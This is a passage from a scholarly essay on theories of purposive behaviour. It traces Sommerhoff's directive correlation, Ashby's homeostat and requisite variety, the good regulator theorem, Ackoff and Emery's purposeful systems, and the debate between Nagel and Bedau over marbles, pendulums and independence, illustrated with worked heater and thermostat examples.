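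Longer time scales can break the tie without mentioning what anyone wants. A hunter who changes to slower cartridges will miss for a while, then learn to aim further ahead of the bird and start hitting again. The aim can thus be adjusted in a second way, by its results. The pheasant will not learn to fly into slower shot. This reply goes beyond the two requirements, and it works only for systems that can learn, which the heater cannot. If we call the heater the responding party, and not the walls, perhaps it is because we already know that heat would leak through the walls in the same way whatever was in the room.

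### Why the definition needs no future cause

Sommerhoff defined the relation by means of a later event, but insisted, as Ramellini quotes him, that "there was nothing in the least teleological in this definition". He meant that nothing in it makes the future determine the present. The focal condition serves to sort the possible pairs into those that would lead to it and those that would not. In the heated room, one can sort them in advance from the rate of heat loss. The sensor reacts to air that is already cold, the circuit reacts to the sensor, and the room's temperature at *t*₂ comes last and affects none of the earlier steps. A power cut shortly after *t*₁ would prevent the outcome, but the heater would still have been giving the output that suited the weather.

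The description therefore still refers to the future, as Sommerhoff thought it must, but the reference is now harmless. It is like the reference to a lock in the description of a key. A locksmith cannot explain what is special about a key's shape without mentioning the lock, but the lock need not have caused that shape, and the description is correct even while the key hangs on its hook.

Ramellini contrasts directive correlation with the vitalists' entelechy. An entelechy would be an agent, something whose own changes cause changes in other things, so anyone who posits one has to find it. A directive correlation is a state of affairs, no more material than the distance between two towns. Ramellini adds that explaining one purposive agent by putting another inside it leaves the second agent's purposiveness unexplained.

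Sommerhoff's readers have not always noticed a limitation of his definition. If a directive correlation is not an agent, it does not explain the behaviour it consists of. Saying that the heater's output is directively correlated to the heat loss does little to explain why it gives 3 kW in a frost. The sensor and the circuit explain that, and in the hare's case natural selection does. The definition does provide a precise statement of what needs explaining, which Sommerhoff thought biology lacked. It also lets an engineer and a zoologist see that they are explaining the same kind of thing.

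### How it differs from feedback

Rosenblueth and colleagues wrote in 1943 that all purposeful behaviour may be considered to require negative feedback. The heater with the outdoor sensor has no such feedback. It receives no information about the room's temperature, so it supplies 2 kW when it is 0 °C outside, however hot the room is. Its output is nevertheless directively correlated with the heat loss, as the snake's strike is with the frog's position. Sommerhoff's definition concerns the match between response and circumstance, and feedback is one way to achieve it.

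An ordinary thermostat is another case of directive correlation. Suppose a thermostat inside the room sets the heater to 2 kW when the room is at exactly 20 °C, and adds 1.9 kW for every degree below that or subtracts as much for every degree above. When it is −10 °C outdoors, the room settles at 19.5 °C with the heater at 2.95 kW. When it is 10 °C outdoors, the room settles at 20.5 °C with the heater at 1.05 kW. The outdoor temperature still governs both the heat loss and the heater's output, and the two match well enough to keep the room near 20 °C. But it now affects the heater through the room's temperature, and the half-degree error keeps the output up on cold days.

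Conant and Ashby, not Sommerhoff, made this difference into a general distinction. In error-controlled regulation, information about a disturbance reaches the regulator only through the disturbance's effect on the thing being regulated. In cause-controlled regulation, the information comes directly from the source. In their example, when a cow's blood cools, a centre in its brain makes the muscles and liver produce more heat. This reflex is error-controlled because the blood has to cool first. But when a stream of ice-cold air is driven past the cow, a sensitive thermometer in its brain shows the temperature rising without first falling, because the skin has detected the cold and the nervous system has acted before any error could develop. On their account, the error-controlled reflex serves only as a reserve.

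Conant and Ashby concluded that control by error is "a primitive and demonstrably inferior method of regulation", because it can never remove all variation from the outcome, whereas control by cause could in principle be perfect. This is true of disturbances that the regulator can detect at their source. A more elaborate thermostat could eliminate a steady half-degree error, but it would still respond only after the room had begun to cool.

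The thermostat does better against other disturbances. If ten guests arrive when it is 0 °C outside, they add about 1 kW of body heat. The outdoor sensor registers only the outside temperature, so its heater continues to supply 2 kW and the room heads for 30 °C. The thermostat turns the heating down, and the room settles at 20.5 °C. An error signal registers every disturbance that affects the room, including those no designer thought of, which is a good reason for a cow to keep the reserve.

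In Sommerhoff's terms, both devices show directive correlation when the coenetic variable is the outdoor temperature, and the one without feedback does so more exactly. Only the thermostat shows it when the coenetic variable is the number of guests. Which device is more purposive therefore depends on the source of variation, which any comparison under his definition must state.

Conant and Ashby adopted a looser version of the definition. They count a regulator as good if, for every value of the disturbance, the regulator and the rest of the system together produce an outcome in the desired set, and they do not require that other combinations fail. The heater fixed at 2 kW is therefore a good regulator as long as the weather stays between −2 °C and 2 °C, although it never responds to anything. They wrote that the formulation had withstood twenty years' scrutiny and covered the great majority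 of accepted cases of regulation. An engineer who wants a warm room has no reason to care whether the heater or the mild weather keeps it warm, but the difference matters to someone asking whether the heater is directed at warmth, who therefore needs Sommerhoff's stricter version.

### Sommerhoff's later versions

Sommerhoff revised the definition in 1969, in an essay on the abstract characteristics of living systems for Fred Emery's collection *Systems Thinking*. He kept the central idea, a match between variables that secures a focal condition. His most important change to the definition was orthogonality, the requirement that the matched variables could have varied separately.

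His next book, *Logic of the living brain* (1974), has a narrower subject. *Analytical Biology* had treated purposiveness as the mark of life in general, and had counted the evolution of an animal's coat as purposive in the same sense as the turn of its head. The later book concentrates on the brain, and therefore on the behaviour and learning of individual animals. This shift suited the definition, which depends on claims about what would have happened under other conditions. Such claims are far easier to test in a laboratory animal than in a lineage.

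Macfarlane's rats, which Sommerhoff discussed in 1974, are a good example. Whether the maze is dry or flooded can serve as the coenetic variable, because it determines both what lies between the rat and the food box and whether the rat runs or swims. The rat reaches the food by running through a dry maze or swimming through a flooded one, but it would not get there by making swimming motions on a dry floor or trying to run in deep water. The experimenter can produce both conditions, and so can test what the rat would do if the maze were flooded.

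The example also raises the question of what should count as one response, since no two runs to the food involve quite the same muscular contractions. Sommerhoff remarks that a list of the responses in such experiments is really a list of goals, which seems to suggest that one should sort responses by what they achieve. That is a fair comment on how psychologists report their results, but building it into the definition would be circular, because *R* would then depend on the goal that the definition is supposed to identify. One can avoid the circle by using rough physical descriptions such as "running" and "swimming", which an observer could apply without knowing where the food is. The two requirements don't need finer descriptions than these.

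## Regulators and self-organising systems, 1952 to 1972

Sommerhoff's definition applies to a system whose responses already suit its circumstances. A kitten meeting a fire for the first time is not yet such a system. It may walk almost into the flames, spit at them, dab at them with a paw, or crouch and stalk them. Later it settles at a distance where it is warm but safe. In *Design for a Brain*, Ashby (1952) asked how a nervous system that works like a machine can change its behaviour in this way, and why learning usually changes behaviour for the better.

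The behaviour of one part of the nervous system cannot be right or wrong by itself. An engine driver who sees a red light may close the throttle by bending the elbow, but from the other side of the cab the same movement opens it. Sommerhoff had likewise held that a response is appropriate only in relation to a circumstance and an outcome. A designer therefore cannot build an adaptive brain by giving each part the correct behaviour in advance, and the parts have to change until they work together.

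### The homeostat

Ashby had a machine of this kind running by 1948, two years before *Analytical Biology* appeared. The homeostat has four units, each with a pivoted magnet. Each unit sends the other three a current proportional to how far its magnet has turned from the centre. These currents push on the other magnets, whose movements change the currents they send back. Adjustable components set the direction and strength of each incoming current. With some settings, the currents return the magnets to the centre after any displacement, while with others they push the magnets away from it faster and faster.

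Each unit also has a stepping switch. When a magnet swings about 45 degrees from the centre, a relay closes and the switch moves to its next position, which changes how the incoming currents act on that magnet. Ashby took the values for each position from a published table of random numbers. Each of the four switches has 25 positions, so there are 25⁴ = 390,625 combinations. A switch keeps stepping until some combination brings its magnet back towards the centre. The machine abandons settings that fail and keeps the first that succeeds, without calculating which are good. Ashby called a system of this type ultrastable.

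In the simplest test, one unit fed its current back into itself. An operator reversed the connection, so that the current added to any displacement, and the magnet kept moving away from the centre. The switch moved once, to a value that happened to work, and the magnet returned. When the operator reversed the connection again, three values failed before a fourth worked. In another test, the operator reversed the effect of one unit on a second, and the switch compensated by reversing the effect of the second on the first. Ashby also joined two magnets with a light glass fibre, which he hadn't thought of doing when he built the machine. The homeostat became unstable until it reached new settings, which stopped working when he removed the fibre.

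The one-unit test fits Sommerhoff's definition well. The coenetic variable is the operator's choice between the two connections, the response is the sign of the value on which the switch settles, and the focal condition is that the magnet stays near the centre. One connection needs a negative value and the other a positive one, and the wrong sign sends the magnet away from the centre. The switch lands on a particular one of its 25 positions partly by luck, but if the first had failed, it would have moved on to another. In this respect the homeostat differs from a visitor who happens to turn a heater's dial to the right setting.

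The homeostat also complicates Perry's 1917 distinction between a thermostat and an animal that learns by trial and error under a lasting drive. The homeostat tries several settings and keeps the one that brings its magnets back, so any feature of the animal that it still lacks must be in the drive.

Ashby compared the homeostat with an automatic pilot connected to the ailerons the wrong way round. An ordinary automatic pilot connected this way would make every roll worse and never correct itself. An ultrastable one would also make the roll worse at first, but the growing roll would trigger its switches until a new setting levelled the plane. This works only if the search ends before the plane crashes. If each of *n* variables has an even chance of landing on a suitable setting, and all must do so at once, the search takes 2ⁿ trials on average, which is 16 for four variables and more than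 a million for twenty. Ashby acknowledged that ultrastability was inadequate in large systems where everything affects everything else, and devoted much of the book to systems in which some variables stay constant for long periods, so that parts can adapt separately.

### In what sense a system can organise itself

In *Principles of the Self-Organizing System* (1962), Ashby argued that, strictly speaking, no machine can organise itself, though it is natural to describe the homeostat as doing so. Let *f* be the rule that takes a machine from its present state *s* to its next state, *f*(*s*). To reorganise itself, the machine would have to replace *f* with another rule. If the replacement depends only on *s*, then *f* and the new rule are both parts of one larger rule, which has not changed. If the replacement depends on anything else, something outside the machine has changed the rule.

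One part of a machine can reorganise another. The homeostat's magnets change from one pattern of behaviour to another because the stepping switches have moved. The change looks spontaneous to anyone who watches only the magnets, but anyone who also watches the switches sees a machine following the same rule throughout. Ashby had already used this point in 1952 to reconcile the view that organisms are strictly determinate with the view that they can change spontaneously. Both can be right if they are about different sets of variables.

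The 1962 paper also separated two meanings of "self-organising". It may mean that parts which began separately become connected, as nerve cells do in an embryo. It may also mean that a bad organisation gives way to a good one, as when a child who reached for the fire comes to avoid it. Ashby insisted that no organisation is good in itself, and used sewer rats to show that even memory can be a disadvantage. These rats take only a little of any unfamiliar food. If a rat-catcher puts out wholesome food for three days and poisoned food on the fourth, a rat that remembers the safe food eats its fill and dies, while a rat without a memory remains as suspicious as on the first day and survives.

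This relativity applies to the homeostat too. Its settings are good because they keep the magnets near the centre, which counts as success only because of how Ashby connected the relays. In organisms, the corresponding limits belong to what Ashby called essential variables, such as body temperature and blood volume, which must stay within a certain range for the organism to live. The homeostat and the organism can both find new ways to stay within their limits, but neither has to choose those limits.

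### Requisite variety

Ashby (1956), in *An Introduction to Cybernetics*, described regulation as a game played on a table. The disturbance picks a row, then the regulator sees the row and picks a column. The entry where they meet is the outcome, and the regulator wins if the outcome belongs to an acceptable set. The table stands for whatever the regulator has to take as given, such as the physics of a room. Ashby matched his terms with Sommerhoff's, adding "If I am not misinterpreting him". The disturbance is the coenetic variable, the regulator's move is the response, and the outcome is the later occurrence. He also paired the table with Sommerhoff's environmental circumstance, but this match is slightly loose. In a heated room, the circumstance is the rate of heat loss, while the table gives the temperature that results from each combination of heat loss and heater output.

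The game leads to a lower limit on what any regulator can achieve. In the heated room there are three disturbances, outdoor temperatures of −10, 0 and 10 °C. If the heater gives 2 kW whatever the weather, the room settles at 10, 20 or 30 °C. Any other fixed output also leaves three outcomes. With two outputs available, at least one of them has to serve for two kinds of weather, and those two give different room temperatures, so at least two outcomes remain. With three outputs, the heater can use a different one each time and bring the outcomes down to one, 20 °C. In general:

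number of outcomes ≥ number of disturbances ÷ number of responses

Ashby preferred to measure the variety *V* of a set by the logarithm of its size, which turns the division into a subtraction:

*V*(outcomes) ≥ *V*(disturbances) − *V*(responses)

Variety is measured in bits when the logarithms are to base 2. Eight kinds of weather have three bits of variety and a heater with two settings has one, so the room temperature keeps at least two bits, or four different values. This is the law of requisite variety, which Ashby summed up as "only variety can destroy variety".

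The law assumes that no outcome appears twice in the same column of the table, so if the regulator keeps making the same response, different disturbances always lead to different outcomes. That is true of exact temperatures in the heated room. It stops being true if "within two degrees of 20 °C" counts as a single outcome, because a heater fixed at 2 kW then produces the same outcome at −1, 0 and 1 °C outdoors. Ashby allowed for such cases by also dividing the number of disturbances by *k*, the maximum number of times an outcome can appear in a column. Here *k* is 3, so three disturbances met by one response can all lead to the same outcome.

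Ashby gives the examples of a tortoise and a fencer without armour. The tortoise's shell reduces all sorts of bites and blows to the same negligible disturbance of the tissues inside, so the tortoise needs no variety of response. The fencer has to anticipate each thrust and parry it suitably. The parries are directively correlated to the thrusts in respect of the fencer's survival, but the shell is not directively correlated to the bites because it does not vary with them. An animal therefore needs directive correlation only to the extent that it lacks protection like a shell.

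The fencer also has to tell one thrust from another, since otherwise his parries would be guesses. Ashby therefore concluded that a regulator's capacity cannot exceed its capacity as a channel of communication. He set an exercise about an insect that faces ten dangers, each of which may or may not be present in any given second, which comes to ten bits per second. If the optic nerve has a hundred fibres that carry twenty bits per second each, the insect has ample capacity. A regulator with enough capacity can still regulate badly. The heater wired backwards has the three outputs it needs but still leaves the room at 0, 20 or 40 °C.

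The law limits how widely a system can meet the capacity criterion once a goal is given, but it doesn't determine what the goal is. Ashby assumed throughout the book that outside considerations had already set the goal, such as keeping an incubating room hot or a refrigerating room cold. He added that a perfect regulator gives control to whoever sets its target. For example, a heating system that can hold any temperature in any weather lets the householder decide the temperature.

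### The good regulator theorem

Conant and Ashby wanted to know whether a successful regulator must also contain a model of what it regulates. They took their five variables from Sommerhoff: all the outcomes that may occur, the good ones among them, the events in the regulator, the events in the rest of the system, and the disturbances, which are his coenetic variable. They then measured success in a way that Sommerhoff had not. For the theorem, a regulator is optimal if it makes the entropy of the outcomes as small as possible:

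*H* = −Σ *p* log *p*

Here *p* is the probability of an outcome, and the sum runs over all outcomes. Entropy is zero when the same outcome always occurs, and grows as the probability spreads over more outcomes.

The theorem is that the simplest optimal regulator responds to the system according to a mapping, which gives each state of the system one response. Suppose that the three outdoor temperatures are equally common, and that the heater always gives the right output at −10 and 10 °C. At 0 °C, it gives 2 kW nine times out of ten and 3 kW the tenth time. The room is then at 20 °C on 29 days out of 30 and at 30 °C on the other, so the entropy of its temperature is about 0.21 bits. If the heater always gave 2 kW at 0 °C, the entropy would be zero.

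The proof generalises this. If a regulator sometimes meets the same state with responses that lead to different outcomes, shifting some probability from the less common outcome to the more common one always lowers the entropy, so the regulator was not optimal. In an optimal regulator, therefore, all the responses to a given state lead to the same outcome. Any of them will do, and the simplest optimal regulator always uses the same one. Its responses are then a mapping of the system's states, which is what Conant and Ashby meant by a model.

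The title of their paper, *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System*, goes further than the proof. Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025) point out in *A "good regulator theorem" for embodied agents*, as two bloggers had before them, that the proof covers only some good regulators. A heating system that switches at random between a gas burner and an electric one, each giving the right output, works perfectly without following a mapping. Conant and Ashby accepted this and called such regulators unnecessarily complex. The thermostat that lets the room drift between 19.5 and 20.5 °C is good by any ordinary standard, but it also falls outside the theorem because a heater that held the room steady would do better.

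The measure of success also leaves out the goal. If a heater kept the room at 35 °C in all weathers, the temperature would have zero entropy and the heater would count as optimal, even if the householder wanted a cooler room. The theorem secures constancy but omits Sommerhoff's focal condition.

Conant and Ashby thought they had founded a "theoretical neurology", since a brain that regulates well would have to model its environment. But a model in their sense is only a mapping from states to responses. It can be a short list of what to do in each state, and can even assign every state the same response. Macfarlane's rat could satisfy the theorem by going the right way at each point in the maze, whether or not it had an inner map.

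### Beliefs that an observer attributes

Researchers in artificial life, who build simple lifelike systems in software and hardware, have made many devices that work with no apparent model. Some steer by sensors wired straight to their motors, much like the swimming creature Holt imagined. Virgo and colleagues proved a theorem that also covers these devices, but they had to redefine "model" to do so.

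They describe an agent and its environment as two connected machines. The agent acts according to its internal state, receives a sensor reading and moves to a new state. An observer decides which combinations of agent state and environment state count as good. The agent is a good regulator if some of these good combinations form a closed set, which the two machines never leave once they are in it. The observer then uses the set to define the agent's "beliefs". In a given state, the agent "believes" that the environment is in one of the states paired with that agent state in the set.

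A simple thermostat, which is not one of their examples, shows how this works. The room warms by one degree each hour when the heater is on and cools by one degree each hour when it is off. The thermostat switches the heater off at 21 °C and on at 19 °C. The closed set has four members: on at 19, on at 20, off at 20 and off at 21. The thermostat "believes" that the room is at 19 or 20 °C when the heater is on, and at 20 or 21 °C when it is off. With the heater on, someone who believed that the room was at 19 or 20 °C would expect 20 or 21 °C an hour later, and would conclude that it was 21 on seeing that reading. The thermostat switches the heater off at that reading, and its new "belief", 20 or 21 °C, includes the correct temperature. This belief is less precise than it could be, which the theory permits as a kind of forgetting.

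The theorem is that an agent is a good regulator if and only if an observer can interpret it as having beliefs that it updates consistently and as taking actions that, according to those beliefs, always keep its goal satisfied. The proof is short because the beliefs are the closed set written in another form.

The thermostat now has something corresponding to the desire and relevant belief that Taylor required of a purposive agent. This does not by itself bring back the mental states that Sommerhoff's definition had left out, because the theorem gives beliefs just as readily to a doorstop. A doorstop has only one state, so its "belief" is always the same, and it can be said to infer only that if the door was all right a moment ago, it still is. Virgo and colleagues accept this and call the interpretation trivial. They contrast it with a detective who eliminates suspects one by one, whose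 attributed beliefs would change with the evidence and reflect real knowledge of the case.

The theorem restores only a way of describing regulators. The interpretation is available exactly when the agent regulates successfully, so it cannot add a fact about the agent's internal workings. It also depends on choices that, as the paper stresses, belong to the observer: where the agent ends and the environment begins, what the agent is trying to do, and how it is doing it. Once the observer has made those choices, whether the interpretation fits is an objective matter, and the interpretation may be very useful to the detective. But it does not explain why the farmer dances for rain. The theorem derives beliefs from success, which the farmer has not had, whereas a belief in Taylor's sense explains the dance even though the belief is false.

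### Changing the circumstances

Fred Emery, a social scientist at the Tavistock Institute in London, wanted Sommerhoff's concept for a different purpose. In *The Next Thirty Years* (Emery, 1967), he considered how the social sciences should plan for the future. They could extrapolate, for example by estimating how many children would be at school in the 1990s and training enough educational psychologists for them. Or they could help change the future, perhaps with a new theory of teaching that made schools less important as places of learning.

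Emery found the same contrast in Sommerhoff. In what he called adaptation, the environment changes and the organism responds. Directive correlation covers this and also cases in which the organism starts the process. Someone who lights a fire changes the environment, and can then respond to the change by cooking, keeping warm or staying in sight of others. Here the coenetic variable is the person's own act. Emery explained the term as coming from a Greek word for "beginning", but it comes from the word for "common". The mistake fits his approach, because he was more interested in where a process starts than in what its two branches share.

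Sommerhoff's definition allows this. Suppose a camper who wants to be comfortable in an hour's time either lights a fire or does not. With a fire, the camper sits beside it in shirtsleeves, and without one, gets into a sleeping bag. Shirtsleeves would be too cold without the fire, and the sleeping bag would be too hot beside it. Comfort therefore depends on matching the response to the circumstance, even though the camper created the circumstance.

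In social science, the environment also includes people pursuing their own goals. Emery argued that if social scientists tried to determine people's future for them, those people would almost certainly outmanoeuvre them, which physical particles cannot do. He thought social scientists should instead widen the range of directive correlations people can form, by letting them take more conditions into account, respond in more ways, or become aware of more goals they could reach. The first two changes easily fit the definition, as a wider range of circumstances and a larger list of responses, but the third does not, because the definition takes one outcome at a time and does not include awareness.

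Emery used the concept more broadly in his later work. According to *Fifty Years On* (2026), a retrospective on his theory of organisations and their environments, in 1977 he defined the environment itself as an "extended social field of directive correlations", which allowed much greater precision and quantification. However, some of Sommerhoff's exactness is hard to carry over to societies. Anyone can check the nine combinations in the heated room, but checking a claim about a society in the same way would require listing the alternative circumstances and responses and saying which pairs would have failed.

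### Changing the goal

Sommerhoff's definition and Ashby's game both keep the goal fixed while everything else varies. People also abandon one goal for another, and Emery and the American systems theorist Russell Ackoff made this the mark of a higher kind of system. Their book *On Purposeful Systems* appeared in 1972. As its publisher Routledge describes it, the book starts from the concepts of traditional mechanism and derives function, choice, goal-seeking and purposefulness from them in turn. Ackoff (1971), in *Towards a System of Systems Concepts*, had set out the main distinctions a year earlier:

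| Type of system | Behaviour | Outcome | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| State-maintaining | Events determine it | Fixed | A heating system with a thermostat |
| Goal-seeking | The system chooses it | Fixed | An electronic rat that solves mazes |
| Purposive | The system chooses it | Events determine it | A computer that plays noughts and crosses or draughts |
| Purposeful | The system chooses it | The system chooses it | A human being |

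Ackoff used "purposive" in a narrow sense. The computer's several goals have winning in common, but an outside instruction determines which game it plays. A purposeful system can change its goals while conditions stay the same. It selects ends as well as means and so, in Ackoff's words, "displays will". Like Sommerhoff, Ackoff defined all four types by what a system can do, without mentioning intentions. He defined the value of an outcome to a purposeful system as the probability that the system would produce it if it could obtain any of the alternatives with certainty.

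Ackoff counted a system as choosing if it can respond differently to the same event in an unchanging environment. The electronic rat turns right when it hits a wall, goes the opposite way if that fails, and then goes back the way it came. Its move depends on what it has just tried, so if the description of the rat includes that record, only one move is possible at each point. Ashby had made the same observation about machines with hidden switches, whose changes look spontaneous to anyone who cannot see the switches. Ackoff defined a system's state by the properties relevant to a particular piece of research, so a system that chooses in one study may merely react in a more detailed one.

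Chance creates a further difficulty for the definition of a purposeful system. Suppose a programmer makes the games computer choose its game, and some of its moves, by a random internal process. It can then win the same game in different ways and switch from one game to the other under constant conditions, which is all the definition requires. By Ackoff's measure of value, it is indifferent between the two games. Few people would say it has a will. It seems to lack a reason for changing its goal, and the definition does not require one.

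If reasons count, it is hard to say which changes of goal come from the system itself. A falcon that has eaten stops hunting, and a person who gets hungry stops reading and makes dinner. Both are merely purposive at that moment if hunger is an event that determines the goal, as the instruction determines the computer's game. But if hunger is part of the animal that does the choosing, the falcon is as purposeful as the person.

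## Marbles, equilibria and the demand for independence, 1950 to 1984

The lowest type of system in Ackoff's scheme maintains a state, as a heating system with a thermostat does. A marble in a bowl also maintains a state. It rolls to the bottom from any starting point in the bowl, and it comes back if someone flicks it up the side. It shows plasticity and persistence, but hardly anyone would say that it is directed at the bottom of the bowl as a falcon is at a pigeon. The same goes for a pendulum that comes to rest after a gust of wind and for a chemical mixture that returns to equilibrium. Nagel conceded that plasticity and persistence occur in "well nigh all processes in which some equilibrium state is restored". In *Goal-directed systems and the good*, Bedau uses the term "equilibrium problem" for the search for a condition that would exclude these cases.

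Nagel rejects the option of accepting that marbles have goals, on the grounds that a concept covering almost every process would mark no distinction and so be superfluous. Sommerhoff's degrees of directive correlation don't help much, because the marble recovers from a flick in any direction, provided the flick isn't strong enough to send it over the rim. Bedau rejects the proposal that a system has a goal only when people take an interest in the state it returns to. He argues that there are surely undiscovered organisms whose goals interest nobody, and that caring where a marble ends up does not give it a goal.

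### How the marble gets in

Sommerhoff's two requirements of 1950 do not obviously exclude the marble. The coenetic variable can be the direction of a flick, left or right. It determines which side of the bowl the marble is on a moment later (the circumstance) and which way the slope pushes it (the response). Of the four combinations of side and push, only two lead to the bottom, a marble on the left pushed right and a marble on the right pushed left, and the bowl produces exactly those two.

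In the heated room, though, all six wrong combinations of weather and heater output are possible, and someone turning the dial by hand can produce them. The heater's circuit therefore achieves something by avoiding them. The bowl achieves nothing comparable because its two wrong combinations are impossible. A slope that pushes a marble on the left further left belongs to an upturned bowl.

Orthogonality makes this difference into a condition by requiring that the matched variables could have varied separately. The word comes from geometry, where orthogonal directions are at right angles, so one can move along either without moving along the other. Sommerhoff's definition needs a condition like this because its second requirement compares the pairs that occur with the pairs that would have failed, and the comparison means little if the failures are physically impossible.

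### Nagel's directively organised systems

Nagel followed Sommerhoff on this point but described the whole system instead of one response and one circumstance. In *The Structure of Science* (1961), he started from a system in some state *G* and a few state variables on which *G* depends, each with a range of possible values. A change in one variable might, by itself, take the system out of *G*. The system is "directively organized" with respect to *G* if the other variables compensate for every such change within a certain range. Nagel also required the variables to be independent, meaning that at any one moment each can take any value in its range, whatever the values of the others.

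He returned to the account in his Dewey Lectures of 1977, with the water in mammals' blood as his main example. The blood stays at about 90 per cent water because the kidneys remove water from it and the muscles release water into it, both at rates that change with need. To use invented figures, suppose that the muscles release 0.1 litres an hour and the kidneys remove the same amount, so the amount of water is steady. The animal then drinks, and 0.4 litres an hour enter the blood from the gut. This would steadily dilute the blood if nothing else changed, but the muscles stop releasing water and the kidneys remove more. They remove slightly over 0.4 litres an hour until they have cleared the water that has already built up, and then 0.4, which balances the gain from the gut.

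Suppes (1980), in *Review of Ernest Nagel, Teleology Revisited*, sums up the 1977 version as requiring that the process be plastic and persistent, and that the variables controlling it be independent over their normal range of values. The blood meets the independence requirement if no law of nature prevents the kidneys from removing 0.4 litres an hour while the muscles release 0.1, or the other way round.

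Nagel gives all his variables the same role, so any of them may start a disturbance or help to correct it, whereas Sommerhoff singles out a response, a circumstance and an earlier cause of both. Nagel's approach suits the body, where many organs adjust to one another, but it leaves open which variables have to be independent of which.

### Looking for a wire to cut

In practice, one can apply the test by finding the connection between a disturbance and the change that compensates for it, breaking that connection, and seeing whether both can still vary. The heater passes easily, because someone who cuts the wire from the outdoor sensor can still work the heater by hand, giving 1 kW in a frost and 3 kW on a mild day.

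The hormone vasopressin plays the role of the wire in controlling the blood's concentration. The pituitary gland releases it when the blood becomes too concentrated, and it makes the kidneys retain water. In one form of diabetes insipidus, the gland releases too little vasopressin, and the patient passes many litres of dilute urine a day even when short of water. The kidneys still work and the blood's concentration still varies, but the kidneys' output no longer matches it.

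A pendulum has no such connection. If a bob of 1 kg hangs on a string 1 metre long and someone pulls it 10 cm to one side, a force of about 1 newton draws it back towards the middle. At 20 cm the force is about 2 newtons. The larger displacement can occur with the smaller force only if someone changes the pendulum, for instance by doubling the length of the string. Nagel used the pendulum in 1961 but chose his variables badly, because he needed the displacement and the restoring force. He argued instead that the force of a gust of wind determines the restoring force, so the two are not independent. But when a brief gust strikes, the bob is hanging straight down and there is no restoring force.

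Chemical equilibrium leads to the same conclusion as the pendulum. Suppose a molecule has two forms, A and B, and a tenth of each turns into the other every minute. With 50 units of each, the mixture is in balance. If someone adds 20 units of A, at first 7 units a minute turn into B and only 5 turn back. The mixture settles at 60 of each, which restores the ratio but not the original amounts. The rate in each direction depends on how much of the reacting form is present. A catalyst speeds up both directions equally, so it cannot move the mixture away from equilibrium.

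Other chemical processes do meet the orthogonality condition. Bacteria make the amino acid isoleucine in several steps, and when isoleucine is plentiful, it attaches to a special site on the first enzyme and slows the whole chain. A mutant enzyme with a faulty site can keep working however much isoleucine there is. Orthogonality therefore does not separate chemistry from life, or simple things from complicated ones.

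Convection cells are harder to classify, because whether they meet the demand for independence depends on which variables are chosen. When a thin layer of oil is heated evenly from below and the temperature difference across it is large enough, the oil divides into cells, with warm oil rising in the middle of each and cooler oil sinking at the edges. If someone stirs the oil, the pattern forms again. The cells fail if the variables are the temperature of a patch of oil and the lift it gets, which are as closely linked as a pendulum's displacement and its restoring force. They pass if the variables are temperature and velocity, since a spoon can push warm oil downwards.

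The same trick works on the pendulum, because a bob at any given position can be moving at any speed. One could reply that the compensating variable must be whatever restores the system, which is the force in the pendulum and the lift in the oil. Both systems then fail the independence requirement, which seems right, but Nagel did not state this rule.

A candle flame also recovers from small disturbances, such as a light puff of air. Its heat melts the wax, the wick draws the melted wax up, and the vapour feeds the flame. In this respect it is like the convection cells. But many candles have a braided wick that curls over as it burns, so that the tip pokes out of the side of the flame and burns away. This keeps the wick, and therefore the flame, at about the same length. Straight twisted wicks keep getting longer until the flame smokes, which is why people used to have to trim them. Replacing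 the braid with a twist breaks the connection between the length of the wick and its rate of burning, yet leaves both able to vary. The fact that a manufacturer chose the braid on purpose cannot count in deciding whether its curl is like the heater's wire or more like the curve of the bowl, and I think orthogonality gives no clear answer.

Flames keep themselves going, so requiring a system to do so would not exclude them. Several later theories of purpose in organisms rely on self-organisation and self-production. García-Valdecasas (2021), in *On the naturalisation of teleology*, argues that the features these theories treat as defining also occur in non-living processes such as autocatalysis, in which a reaction makes the substance that speeds it up.

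### The governor and the broken bowl

The philosopher Andrew Woodfield, in *Teleology* (1976), objected that requiring the compensation to be independent of the disturbance would exclude genuine cases, such as the thermostat and the kidney, along with the marble. In every goal-directed system that is working properly, the compensation depends on the disturbance, since that is what working properly means. As long as the wire is intact, for example, the heater cannot give 1 kW at −10 °C.

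Nagel replied in 1977 that the variables must be independent apart from the connection that the system itself sets up. His example was the Watt governor of a steam engine, in which the engine spins a pair of weighted arms. When the engine runs faster, the arms swing outwards and partly close the steam valve. If someone disconnects the governor, any speed of the engine is compatible with any spread of the arms, because no law of nature links the two. Nagel accepted that if a law of nature did link them, the engine and governor would no longer count as goal-directed.

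Bedau replied that breaking the bowl, or slicing off its sides, also destroys the match between the marble's displacement and the force that restores it. That match depends on the shape of the bowl as well as on gravity, just as the governor's match depends on a coupling as well as on mechanics. If taking the governor apart shows that its variables are independent, then breaking the bowl shows that the marble's are too.

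The two cases differ slightly. Someone can hold an unhitched governor's arms at any spread while the engine runs at any speed. Breaking the bowl leaves nothing to push the marble back, and getting a different push at the same distance from the centre requires a differently shaped bowl. But this looks more like a difference in how easily one can rearrange the parts than a difference between having a goal and lacking one.

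The governor raises a further difficulty, because the result of the independence test depends on which variables one picks. Arms 40 cm long, pivoted at the shaft, hang at about 52 degrees from the vertical when the shaft turns 60 times a minute and at about 63 degrees when it turns 70 times. The laws of motion fix these angles as firmly as they fix the pull on a pendulum. So the speed of the governor's shaft and the spread of its arms fail the test, while the speed of the engine and the opening of the valve pass. The same is probably true of most mechanisms. Each step follows from physics once the parts are in place, and two variables are independent only if a coupling somewhere between them can be broken.

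The source of the energy gives a firmer distinction. Energy from the flick carries the marble back to the bottom, and the displaced pendulum and the disturbed mixture are similar. The heater draws on the mains, and the governor controls steam from a boiler. In 1943 Rosenblueth and colleagues had required purposeful behaviour to be active in roughly this sense, though Rosenblueth and Wiener dropped the requirement in 1950. It would exclude marbles and pendulums without any argument about independence, but not flames, which burn their own fuel, or convection cells, which run on a steady supply of heat.

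### Independent of what?

Bedau also considered other readings of Nagel's condition and offered pendulums as counterexamples to nearly all of them. If a goal-directed system needs only two independent variables, a pendulum qualifies when its bob hangs on a rubber band whose length changes with temperature, or when it hangs from a rising balloon, so that gravity weakens slightly. Most real pendulums would qualify anyway, because conditions such as air resistance vary. If the system needs two independent *restoring* forces, like those the kidneys and muscles exert on the blood, a pendulum with a steel bob above a magnet has them too. Requiring the restoring forces to be coordinated excludes the magnetic pendulum, but also the kidneys and muscles, because on Nagel's simplified account each responds only to the state of the blood.

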